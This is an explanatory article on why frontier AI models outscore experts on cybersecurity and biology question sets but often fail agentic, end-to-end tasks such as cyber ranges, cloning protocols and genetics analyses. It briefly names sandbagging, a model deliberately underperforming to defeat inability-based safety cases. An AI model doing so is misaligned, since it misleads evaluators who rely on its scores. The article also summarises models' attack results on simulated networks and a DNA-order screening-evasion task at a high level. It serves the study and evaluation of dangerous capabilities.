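# When AI models pass expert knowledge tests but fail to carry out the task

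## Two kinds of test and three explanations for their disagreement

AI developers and government institutes test models for skills that could cause serious harm, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Some tests consist of questions, while others give the model software tools and a task to complete. Since about 2024, the two kinds of test have often disagreed, with models answering questions as well as people with doctorates but failing to complete related tasks from start to finish. Developers and governments use both kinds of result to judge whether a model is dangerous, so they need to know how to interpret the disagreement.

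The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. A model connected to software that also lets it run commands, write files and search the web is called an agent.

### Three tests on joining DNA

Molecular cloning, the routine laboratory work of building a piece of DNA and copying it in bacteria, provides a harmless example of each kind of test. Gibson assembly, a common cloning method, joins DNA fragments whose ends share a short sequence.

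A knowledge benchmark scores a model's answers to domain questions and doesn't require the model to act in an environment. A question might be what two neighbouring fragments must have in common before Gibson assembly can join them. Free-text answers reveal more than multiple-choice answers, which are easy to mark, but they need a grader. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested models since November 2023, describes a typical benchmark from May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Experts wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, the models answered in free text, and another model marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. The automated grader almost never passed an answer that human graders had failed, but it agreed with them less about which answers deserved partial credit than they agreed with one another.

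A troubleshooting test is a knowledge benchmark in which the model must explain why a procedure went wrong and how to fix it. Biologists wrote such questions for *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) by taking a working protocol and adding an error that would clearly ruin the result, such as a changed incubation temperature. They then described the ruined result and asked for the cause. For Gibson assembly, they might write that the tube held no joined DNA. The prompt requests a single error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.

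An agentic evaluation lets a model use tools over many steps and scores the result. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), models write a script that makes a liquid-handling robot carry out Gibson assembly. The robot moves measured amounts of fluid between wells. The model gets a command line, Python with biology libraries, web search and a robot simulator for testing its script before submitting it. A program then checks whether the code runs, whether the volumes of DNA and reagents are right, and whether the incubation follows the protocol. The model earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, and its final score is the mean of ten runs.

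An end-to-end task is stricter because the model must reach the final goal without human help. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) runs a model's cloning protocol in a simulator. The protocol passes only if it finishes with one isolated product that matches a hidden target sequence, so a protocol that fails at its last step gets no credit.

### Scaffolds, baselines and refusals

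A score also depends on how the evaluators ran the test. One factor is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory. The scaffold runs each command the model issues and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. In its 2024 tests, UK AISI supplied a Python interpreter, a command shell and a file editor. It stopped each attempt when the agent finished or reached its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit was 300,000 tokens for short tasks and 10 million for long ones.

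Building a good scaffold is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the other parts: better prompts, better settings, extra training in the domain, and ways around the model's safeguards. The institute admits that its elicitation still falls well short of what a well-motivated user could achieve. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

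"Expert level" refers to an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same test under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the score. UK AISI gave its experts web search and up to an hour for each question. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with at least two years of Python, barred them from using AI, allowed them up to five hours for a task and paid $200 for each one they finished. Those biologists had to solve every task by writing code, so a model that scores above them has outscored biologists writing Python. For designing DNA fragments, a biologist would more naturally use a dedicated design tool, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the format lowered the human scores.

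Refusals also complicate the results, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests and biology tests often trigger this training. Counting a refusal as a failure confuses unwillingness with inability, so evaluators may report a refusal-corrected score, which covers only the items the model did not refuse. If a model refuses six runs out of ten and averages 0.9 on the rest, its refusal-corrected score is 0.9, but its score is 0.36 when refusals count as zeros. The corrected score is based on only four runs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues flag a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the samples.

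### From chat questions to simulated attacks

UK AISI came to use agentic evaluations alongside its question sets. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes question sets as "broad but shallow tools" that help evaluators decide where to look more closely. The questions were also becoming easier for models, whose accuracy on one set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

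In cybersecurity, UK AISI first probed models through chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the model must exploit weaknesses in a target system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can mark them instantly by checking the string. But each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step range that runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI reported that a model had completed both of the institute's ranges by May 2026, though neither contained active defenders.

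Tests in biology and chemistry later changed in the same way. In May 2024, UK AISI acknowledged that its tests in those fields had focused on retrieving knowledge and said it was developing tasks modelled on capture-the-flag challenges.

### Why evaluators run both

Much of the interest in what models fail to do comes from the inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it cannot do, or help with, a given harmful task. *Safety Cases* (2024) compares such a model to a diamond robber who is an infant, so the diamond does not need to be locked up. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers had relied mainly on this kind of argument until then.

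*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattacks. Evaluators first describe a way the model could cause harm, such as enabling an unskilled person to find weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure. They cannot test that directly, so they choose a proxy task, a concrete exercise on which performance should reflect the real ability. If the model scores below a set threshold, they conclude that it cannot cause that harm. This conclusion holds only if a model able to cause the harm would also pass the proxy task, and only if the evaluators properly elicited the model's abilities. It can also fail if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

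Sources disagree on whether a trained refusal counts as inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats it as one of a model's intrinsic limits, but Goemans and colleagues require that the inability hold even with no safeguards in place. Their rule is safer because users do find ways around refusals, and it makes the refusal-corrected score the relevant one.

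Evaluators start with question sets because they take only days to run and cover a wide field. Under a pilot scheme, UK AISI moves on to slower tests when the quick ones turn up something worrying or surprising. The slower tests can include weeks of work by experts and trials with human participants. If a model cannot answer basic questions about cloning, evaluators have little reason to go further, although the institute regards it as an open question how often the quick tests miss a real capability. Once a model's answers reach expert level, evaluators can no longer use the question set to support an inability argument and have to test whether the model can carry out the task. In biology, Liu and colleagues argue that question scores establish that models have expert knowledge but leave open whether it carries over into work with tools. Goemans and colleagues add another reason for agentic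 tests, which is that an attacker with technical skill could build an agent around a model, and the agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

### The puzzle and three ways to explain it

Models of the same generation can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that they far outperformed biologists with doctorates on questions and troubleshooting but struggled to design a plasmid, a small circle of DNA, from start to finish. A year later, the best of the eight systems that Sivakumar and colleagues tested passed 30.6% of their cloning tasks. ABC-Bench is an exception, since every model that Liu and colleagues tested on it beat the median expert.

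Any of the three usual explanations could explain one common failure in BenchBench-Cloning. To copy a stretch of DNA, a biologist adds two primers, short strands that mark where copying starts and ends. The models often chose primers that each matched the right sequence but could not work together, because they stuck to each other or needed temperatures that were too different.

Masked competence is the explanation that a model has the domain knowledge but fails to apply it because of general weaknesses as an agent. For example, the model could state, if asked, that primers must suit each other, but in the middle of a long job it does not check that they do, or it forgets a condition it read earlier. Sivakumar and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They write that failures are "rarely a matter of missing basic knowledge" and point to the difficulty of maintaining context over long tasks.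 If they are right, giving the model a cloning manual should help little, but it should help a great deal to provide a better scaffold, a larger budget, or a human helper who knows no biology and only keeps the model on task.

A knowledge shortfall means that the model lacks domain knowledge that the task requires but the questions did not test. A question set may cover what a primer does but not which primer pairs fail in which reactions, something biologists learn by watching reactions fail. The same benchmark gives some support to this explanation too, since its creators describe several of the models' errors as ones a molecular biologist would normally foresee. If this explanation is right, the manual should help, provided it contains the missing facts, and a better scaffold should add little. An experienced biologist could also rescue the job, but a novice could not, because the helper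 would have to supply the missing knowledge.

Another explanation is that the two scores cannot be compared directly, and the gap between them comes largely from how evaluators built the tests. In the cloning simulator, one bad primer pair makes the whole protocol fail, whereas a question set would give credit for everything else the model got right. The baselines also differ. Experts scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, while the biologists in ABC-Bench averaged 20% on the robot task. A model that scored 38% on both would match the experts on the questions and score nearly twice as high as the biologists on the robot task. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when evaluators use the same content, scoring rule and baseline for both tests, even if the model stays the same. The explanation predicts no particular pattern when evaluators add knowledge, tools or a helper,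 since any of these might raise either score.

These predictions are hard to test because a single addition often supplies more than one kind of help. Web search is both a tool and a source of knowledge. A helper may supply persistence by saying "you forgot to run the simulator" or knowledge of biology by saying "those primers will stick together." The cleanest comparison uses two versions of a task with the same domain content, only one of which requires execution with tools. If a model passes the written version and fails the other, missing domain knowledge is an unlikely cause. More than one explanation can also be true at once, and their relative importance can vary by task.

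### Acting alone and helping a person

An agentic evaluation tests whether a model can do a task alone. To test whether the model can help a person do the task, evaluators measure uplift, the improvement in the person's performance with the model's help. They usually run a trial in which one group works with the model and another uses ordinary resources such as internet search. An inability argument has to rule out both doing the task alone and helping a person do it, so failure in an agentic evaluation supports only part of the argument.

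A model can be bad at carrying out a task but still useful to a person doing it, and the reverse can also be true. For example, a model that forgets constraints halfway through a job may still be a good adviser to someone who remembers them. But someone who has no robot, or who doesn't know what to ask for, would get little use from a model that writes flawless robot scripts.

Some experiments fall in between. Liu and colleagues ran the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high writing the scripts. A human assistant photographed the robot's deck, told the model which wells held the DNA and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced correctly joined DNA, a better record than in simulation, where the model had not always checked its work thoroughly. The experiment was not an end-to-end success, because a person relayed the errors. It also did not measure uplift,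 because nobody recorded how the assistant would have done without the model.

The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that debates about biological weapons often conflate the two questions, which distorts judgements about who gains from AI. It describes current AI agents as good at planning and at running structured, software-controlled workflows, but poor at hands-on bench work and open-ended troubleshooting. If that is right, a well-funded group with automated equipment has more to gain from these agents than an amateur working alone.

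## Cybersecurity scores on questions and on attacks

In late 2025, models were far better at answering cybersecurity questions than at carrying out attacks. By December 2026, the gap had closed for many hacking puzzles and for attacks on small simulated networks, but it remained for harder attacks and some defensive work.

### The gap in October 2025

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested models on both questions and hands-on work. Their benchmark has five categories:

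- Knowledge benchmarks contain thousands of questions, most of them multiple-choice.
- Privacy tests check whether a model can find and mask personal data.
- Capture-the-flag challenges cover fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).
- Attack-and-defence contests give two teams identical vulnerable services. Each team tries to break into the other's services while repairing its own and keeping them running.
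- The ten cyber ranges are short, and most need only a handful of techniques each.

Models scored roughly 70% to 89% on the knowledge benchmarks but only 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests. The model alias1 correctly answered 89% of the questions in the CyberMetric set. It solved 31% of Cybench, a widely used collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and 50% of the cyber range challenges. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias1, so they had an interest in how it compared with its rivals. But OpenAI's GPT-5 showed a similar gap, scoring 87% on CyberMetric, 28% on Cybench and 60% on the ranges.

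The question scores also differed little between models that were strong at hacking and models that were weak at it. All five models with a CyberMetric score got between 87% and 89%. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 88%, one point above GPT-5, but it solved only 10% of the Cybench puzzles. GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many.

The figure of 20% to 40% is weaker evidence of a gap in ability than the Cybench and range results, because it is a win rate, while they count tasks that the models solved. In the main contest, teams of two agents, one attacking and one defending, met for 20 minutes on each of ten machines. GPT-5 won 40% of its contests and drew another 40%, while alias1 won 25% and drew 45%. If two equally skilled teams draw 40% of their contests, each wins only 30%, however good they both are. Subtracting a win rate from a question score therefore does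 not measure a gap in ability.

### Puzzles and networks in 2026

The gap on Cybench closed within months. The best Cybench score in CAIBench was 46%. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cybench score of 93%, reported by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6, which is higher than any CyberMetric score in CAIBench. Some of that rise may come from differences in how the two companies ran the test.

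UK AISI saw a similar rise on its own capture-the-flag challenges, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Mythos Preview did less well on The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step range. It was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The size of the gap between its puzzle and range results depends on the scoring rule. Its range score is 69% if each completed step counts, which is close to its result on the puzzles, but 30% if only finished attacks count.

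Progress continued without a new model release. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint (a newer version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

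Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and UK AISI later reported 3 of 10.

By then UK AISI's self-contained tasks had become too easy to rank the best models. UK AISI estimates that six of the tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. The newer models solved almost all of these six on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. UK AISI expects larger token budgets to raise scores on the ranges too. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time but failed 4 of 10 attempts on the 20-hour range. That range is longer than any of the six tasks and requires an attacker to move between machines. It is unclear from the results which of these differences made it harder.

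Both ranges leave out things that make a real attack difficult. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, the model starts with access to the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

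### Lower scores on newly built tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI says this means the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

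OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). OpenAI was concerned that these older vulnerabilities might have been in models' training data, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new version.

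Memorisation could explain such a drop, but the recent vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit. Either way, the 100% score is a poor guide to how Astra will do on flaws disclosed after its training. Astra still scored far higher than its predecessor on the new set, so the improvement between the two models was real.

GPT-5.5 also scored low on a new two-part benchmark in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The web part uses 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. An agent receives only the address of an application and has to find a way in. The network part uses eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The agent starts from an entry point and has to take over further machines. GPT-5.5, the best of six systems, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

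Liu, Dai and colleagues also gave the agents hints about the target, such as which pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out. More concrete hints helped, but GPT-5.5 still solved only 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the network tasks, so finding the weak point was only part of the difficulty. The agents often missed hidden pages, gave different results on repeated runs and failed partway through attacks with several steps. Breaking in from outside was the harder part here, and UK AISI's first two ranges don't include that step.

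Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, designed a benchmark to test whether models can combine skills they have separately. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how its staff study real incidents and record the decisions the attackers faced. They arrange these decisions in an attack tree, a diagram of which steps depend on which others, and build a new network around it. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that no model can train on them. The scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived.

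According to Irregular, models often do well at single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. If so, single-task tests make models look more dangerous than they are, because they don't measure these failures. Irregular nevertheless concludes that such tests underestimate risk.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for Astra and Sol on CyScenarioBench and on a set of single tasks. It also covers FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The table combines these results with OpenAI's.

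| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: whole scenarios | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: real products | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
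| ExploitBench: older vulnerabilities | OpenAI | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench: June to August 2026 | OpenAI | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Every test in the table requires action, but Sol's results still show a large gap. It scored 85% or more on two kinds of single task but only 27% on whole scenarios. Failures that accumulate over several steps could produce a drop of this size. A model that succeeds at each of eight independent steps 85% of the time will complete all eight only 27% of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which improves their chances, but a low score on a long task need not mean that the model lacks any particular skill. Astra narrowed the gap and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

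OpenAI and Irregular describe Astra's limits differently. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, the model could use unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in hardened browsers. Irregular found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", and in its browser example the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections. The two may have tested different targets or may disagree about what counts as hardened.

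### Networks with defences

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defenders could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. The attacker reached between 41% and 100% of its targets without defenders, depending on the scenario, and between 0% and 55% with them.

In a military exercise, the attacker went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. In a company network, the defenders slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed, and it took over 45% fewer machines.

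These results show that an agent's score on an undefended range can greatly overstate how well it would do against a defender. They do not measure how well it would do against a human security team. In one set-up, the defending agent had full control of every machine and could repair weaknesses across the whole network, so the attacker may have failed simply because the defender had closed the way in. The experiments also date from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

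UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test later in the year on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

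The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no instructions on how to do it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

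Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company's network. The machines ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, Zorz notes, because it let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs are therefore strong evidence that models can move through a hardened network on their own, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside.

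### Finding an attack in the logs

Defenders also have to notice attacks, and models did very badly at this in the spring of 2026. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on threat hunting, which means searching a computer system's records for signs of an intruder. Each model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw log entries from Windows machines. Without hints or guiding questions, it had to write its own database queries and mark the exact times of the malicious events.

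The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly marked 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found all of them in any run. To pass as fit to work without supervision, Chona and colleagues required a model to find at least half the events for every attacker tactic. Opus 4.6 met this threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models met it for none. The researchers contrast these results with models' strong scores on security question sets.

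The 3.8% score probably understates how useful the models were. One intrusion can leave many traces in the logs, and an analyst who notices a few of them can raise the alarm and investigate further. The score is also hard to judge without knowing how a human analyst would do with the same logs and tools. But a model that misses every event for some tactics would leave a defender exposed to those tactics, and the results by tactic suggest this was a serious risk.

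Models did better at defensive work that involved fixing machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, captured no flags as an attacker on one set of simulated networks, but as a defender on the same networks it kept flags from the attacker as effectively as Claude Opus 4.6. On a more complex company network, it detected the attacker quickly but made critical mistakes, including locking itself out, and lost 11 of 13 machines.

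People have also used models to find weaknesses in real systems. UK AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of the institute's cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Because experts directed the work, it does not show that the models could have done it alone.

### Where a gap remained in December 2026

On self-contained hacking tasks and on taking over a small, unmonitored network, the best models scored at least as high as models had scored on knowledge benchmarks in 2025. On these tasks, they no longer showed the gap that CAIBench had measured.

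Avoiding detection was an exception. Astra scored only one point higher than Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks, although it improved on everything else in the table. Evasion matters most against a staffed security team, and none of the ranges described here included one. Well-protected products were another exception. Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Astra also left most of the "Medium" and "Hard" challenges unsolved.

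The low scores on breaking into unfamiliar web applications and on threat hunting come from models that Astra has since overtaken, so they don't show how large the gap was by the end of the year. Some testers doubt that existing tests could measure the gap anyway. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. But he thought the field was far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

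## Biology and chemistry scores on questions and on workflows

In 2026, the best models answered questions about laboratory biology better than any expert who took the same tests. They also beat most biologists on several short computing tasks. They still failed most of the time on longer workflows, where one early mistake can spoil the result. Chemistry has fewer tests of whether models can carry out tasks, and most of these use simulated laboratories or leave out the strongest models.

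### Expert-level answers

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests troubleshooting in practical work with viruses. It belongs to SecureBio, an organisation in Massachusetts that tests models for biological risks. The test's 322 questions cover techniques such as isolating viruses and growing cells. Some include images, and some require tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. The test leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

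Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Under this rule, a model can score near 50% even if it judges most statements correctly. For example, a model that judged 90% of statements correctly, with independent errors, would get only about 53% of six-statement questions right. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions in a newer version of the test.

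Models had overtaken experts on virology troubleshooting by 2025, according to work by Götting and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite in their ABC-Bench paper. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it. Of the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously beaten all the experts.

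GPT-5.5 also beat the experts on SecureBio's three other question sets. The expert figures in the table come from Reflection AI and the model's scores come from SecureBio. The two organizations did not always use the same version of a test.

| Question set | Subject | Experts | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% (text-only questions) | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | Median below 33% | 56.2% |
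| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | Median below 31% | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, answered in free text | Mean below 14% | 53.2% |

On molecular biology and human pathogens, the experts answered only the questions in their specialty, while GPT-5.5 answered all of them. The table therefore probably understates the model's lead over any single expert.

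OpenAI's next flagship model again outscored every expert on all four sets, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Biology. Reflection AI compared 13 models that anyone can download, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached a similar level, scoring 56.4% on the text-only virology questions.

UK AISI has two private question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models passed the biology baseline in early 2024. By late 2025, the best models exceeded it by about 60%, which corresponds to a score of about 61%. Models had a smaller advantage in chemistry but were improving quickly.

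The models' lead over experts was larger on troubleshooting questions. On the biology ones, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%.

UK AISI also had models write full laboratory protocols, which an automated judge scored from 1 to 10. A protocol scoring below 5 lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory tests later confirmed that some could work. Writing a protocol takes more planning than answering a question, but the model doesn't have to operate tools or deal with the results of its own mistakes.

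### Short tasks with software tools

ABC-Bench has two tasks besides the robot task described earlier. In the fragment design task, an agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that are short enough for a company to manufacture and that Gibson assembly can rejoin. In the screening task, an agent tries to get a design past the checks that manufacturers run on orders.

The biologists averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the screening task and 0.20 on the robot task, where 1 is a perfect score. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, all of which beat the median biologist on the tasks they attempted. The models scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on fragment design and between 0.51 and 1.00 on the robot task.

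On fragment design, a model could beat the median biologist with hardly any correct work. Liu and colleagues publish the biologists' average score and each model's percentile among the 12 biologists, which together imply that one biologist got full marks, four scored about 0.75 and seven scored close to zero. Five of the eight models outscored 11 of the 12 biologists, which is a stronger result than beating the median.

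Models did worse on the screening task. Four refused all or nearly all attempts, and the others scored between 0.39 and 0.78. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has published a protocol for this task, whereas the other two are well documented. The biologists did about as well on it as on the robot task, so it was not harder for everyone. The models' lower scores are consistent with a lack of knowledge, but they could also mean that models are worse at inventing a method than at applying one. By mid-2026, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals had set a new high score on the task.

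Sequencing confirmed all three successful assemblies in the laboratory experiment described earlier. Most of o4-mini-high's errors were in the robot's commands, such as the exact name of a plastic plate or the instruction for the gripper. It consistently fixed these errors after seeing one error message. Once a script ran, it carried out the procedure correctly.

The model worked out the volumes of liquid itself but had the instructions from a commercial kit, so the experiment tested a standard procedure. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the experiment took place in June 2025 and concludes that models can perform certain steps in assembling viral DNA but cannot yet automate the whole process.

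Newer models still made simple mistakes with tools. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three ABC-Bench tasks, and SecureBio judged its biological reasoning to be strong. But it sometimes submitted Python scripts with indentation errors, which are enough to stop a script from running. This is a clear case of masked competence because the errors don't reflect the model's knowledge of biology.

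SecureBio's ABLE benchmark tests agents on protein design with specialised AI tools, such as AlphaFold3, which predicts a protein's shape. One of its nine tasks is planning the whole workflow, and the other eight are steps within it, such as finding a protein's structure in a database, preparing the file and choosing the best of several redesigned proteins.

GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on the ABLE attempts it did not refuse, but it refused so many that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every task it did not refuse. Each task is scored separately, so these results do not show that a model could carry one design through the whole workflow.

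ReproBAIT comes closer to an end-to-end task. An agent has to rebuild a biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance. That average could mean that nearly all the versions worked fairly well, or that most matched the originals and a few failed completely. SecureBio's own biologists also worked with the model and found it useful even to experts, but a person still had to make up for its poor judgement.

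### Longer workflows

Models had more trouble when they had to combine several steps. In UK AISI's plasmid task, they could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even when the instructions did not name the sequences, but they then sometimes put them together in the wrong order.

LABBench2, by Laurent and colleagues, helps separate biological knowledge from the ability to find information, because it varies how much the model has to find for itself. On questions about scientific figures, models were most accurate when given the image, less accurate when given the whole paper, and least accurate when they had to find the paper themselves. On questions about DNA, they did nearly as well when the sequence was in a file as when it was in the prompt, but very badly when they had to fetch it from a database.

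The biology was the same in each version, so missing biological knowledge cannot explain most of that drop. Models also made mistakes with long DNA sequences, where one wrong letter can ruin an answer. Tools for running code helped a great deal with this. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

Models scored 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on the original LAB-Bench from 2024. That drop is harder to interpret because Laurent and colleagues added files and searches, wrote many new questions, and removed the multiple-choice options all at once. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

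Models had already exceeded the human score on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about cloning. In October 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, the best model on their cloning benchmark, succeeded in 27.0% of its attempts to write a protocol for a specified plasmid. Over ten attempts per task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once, so it could produce a working protocol for most tasks, but not reliably. A scientist with a good simulator could discard the failures, but without one, they might spend days at the bench before discovering the mistake.

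In other tasks in the same benchmark, the model had to decide which pieces of DNA an experiment required. One experiment needed five, including a control to rule out an alternative explanation of the result. The eight systems submitted 39 designs, and 38 had the other four pieces right. None of the 39 included the control, even though several systems mentioned the alternative explanation in their written answers.

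Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench-Pro*, found a similar weakness in data analysis. Their benchmark, built at OpenAI, has 129 problems in genetics and related fields. An agent receives messy data, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. It has to clean the data, choose a statistical method and check whether the result makes sense. A wrong choice at any stage leads to a wrong final answer.

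Real data often allow several defensible analyses, which makes grading difficult. Li and Ho therefore simulated the data so that each problem had one defensible answer. They also ran plausible but incorrect analyses to make sure these gave clearly different results. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, and its Sol Pro version solved 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company, solved 16.0%. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis it should have ruled out. Stronger models were better mainly at acting on such signs, and less so at noticing them.

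GPT-5.5 solved only 12.0% of the GeneBench-Pro problems, although it had beaten every expert on SecureBio's question sets. The two results cover different subjects, statistical genetics and laboratory virology, so the difference between them does not measure how much of its knowledge went unused. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate on GeneBench-Pro more than doubled, while the VCT score rose by about two percentage points and the molecular biology score by about four. Models can therefore get much better at completing workflows while their scores on questions barely change. All of these results predate GPT-6.

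### Instruments and materials

The evidence for chemistry and materials is limited. The clearest comparison between answering questions and carrying out tasks comes from a microscope study that used models that are now old.

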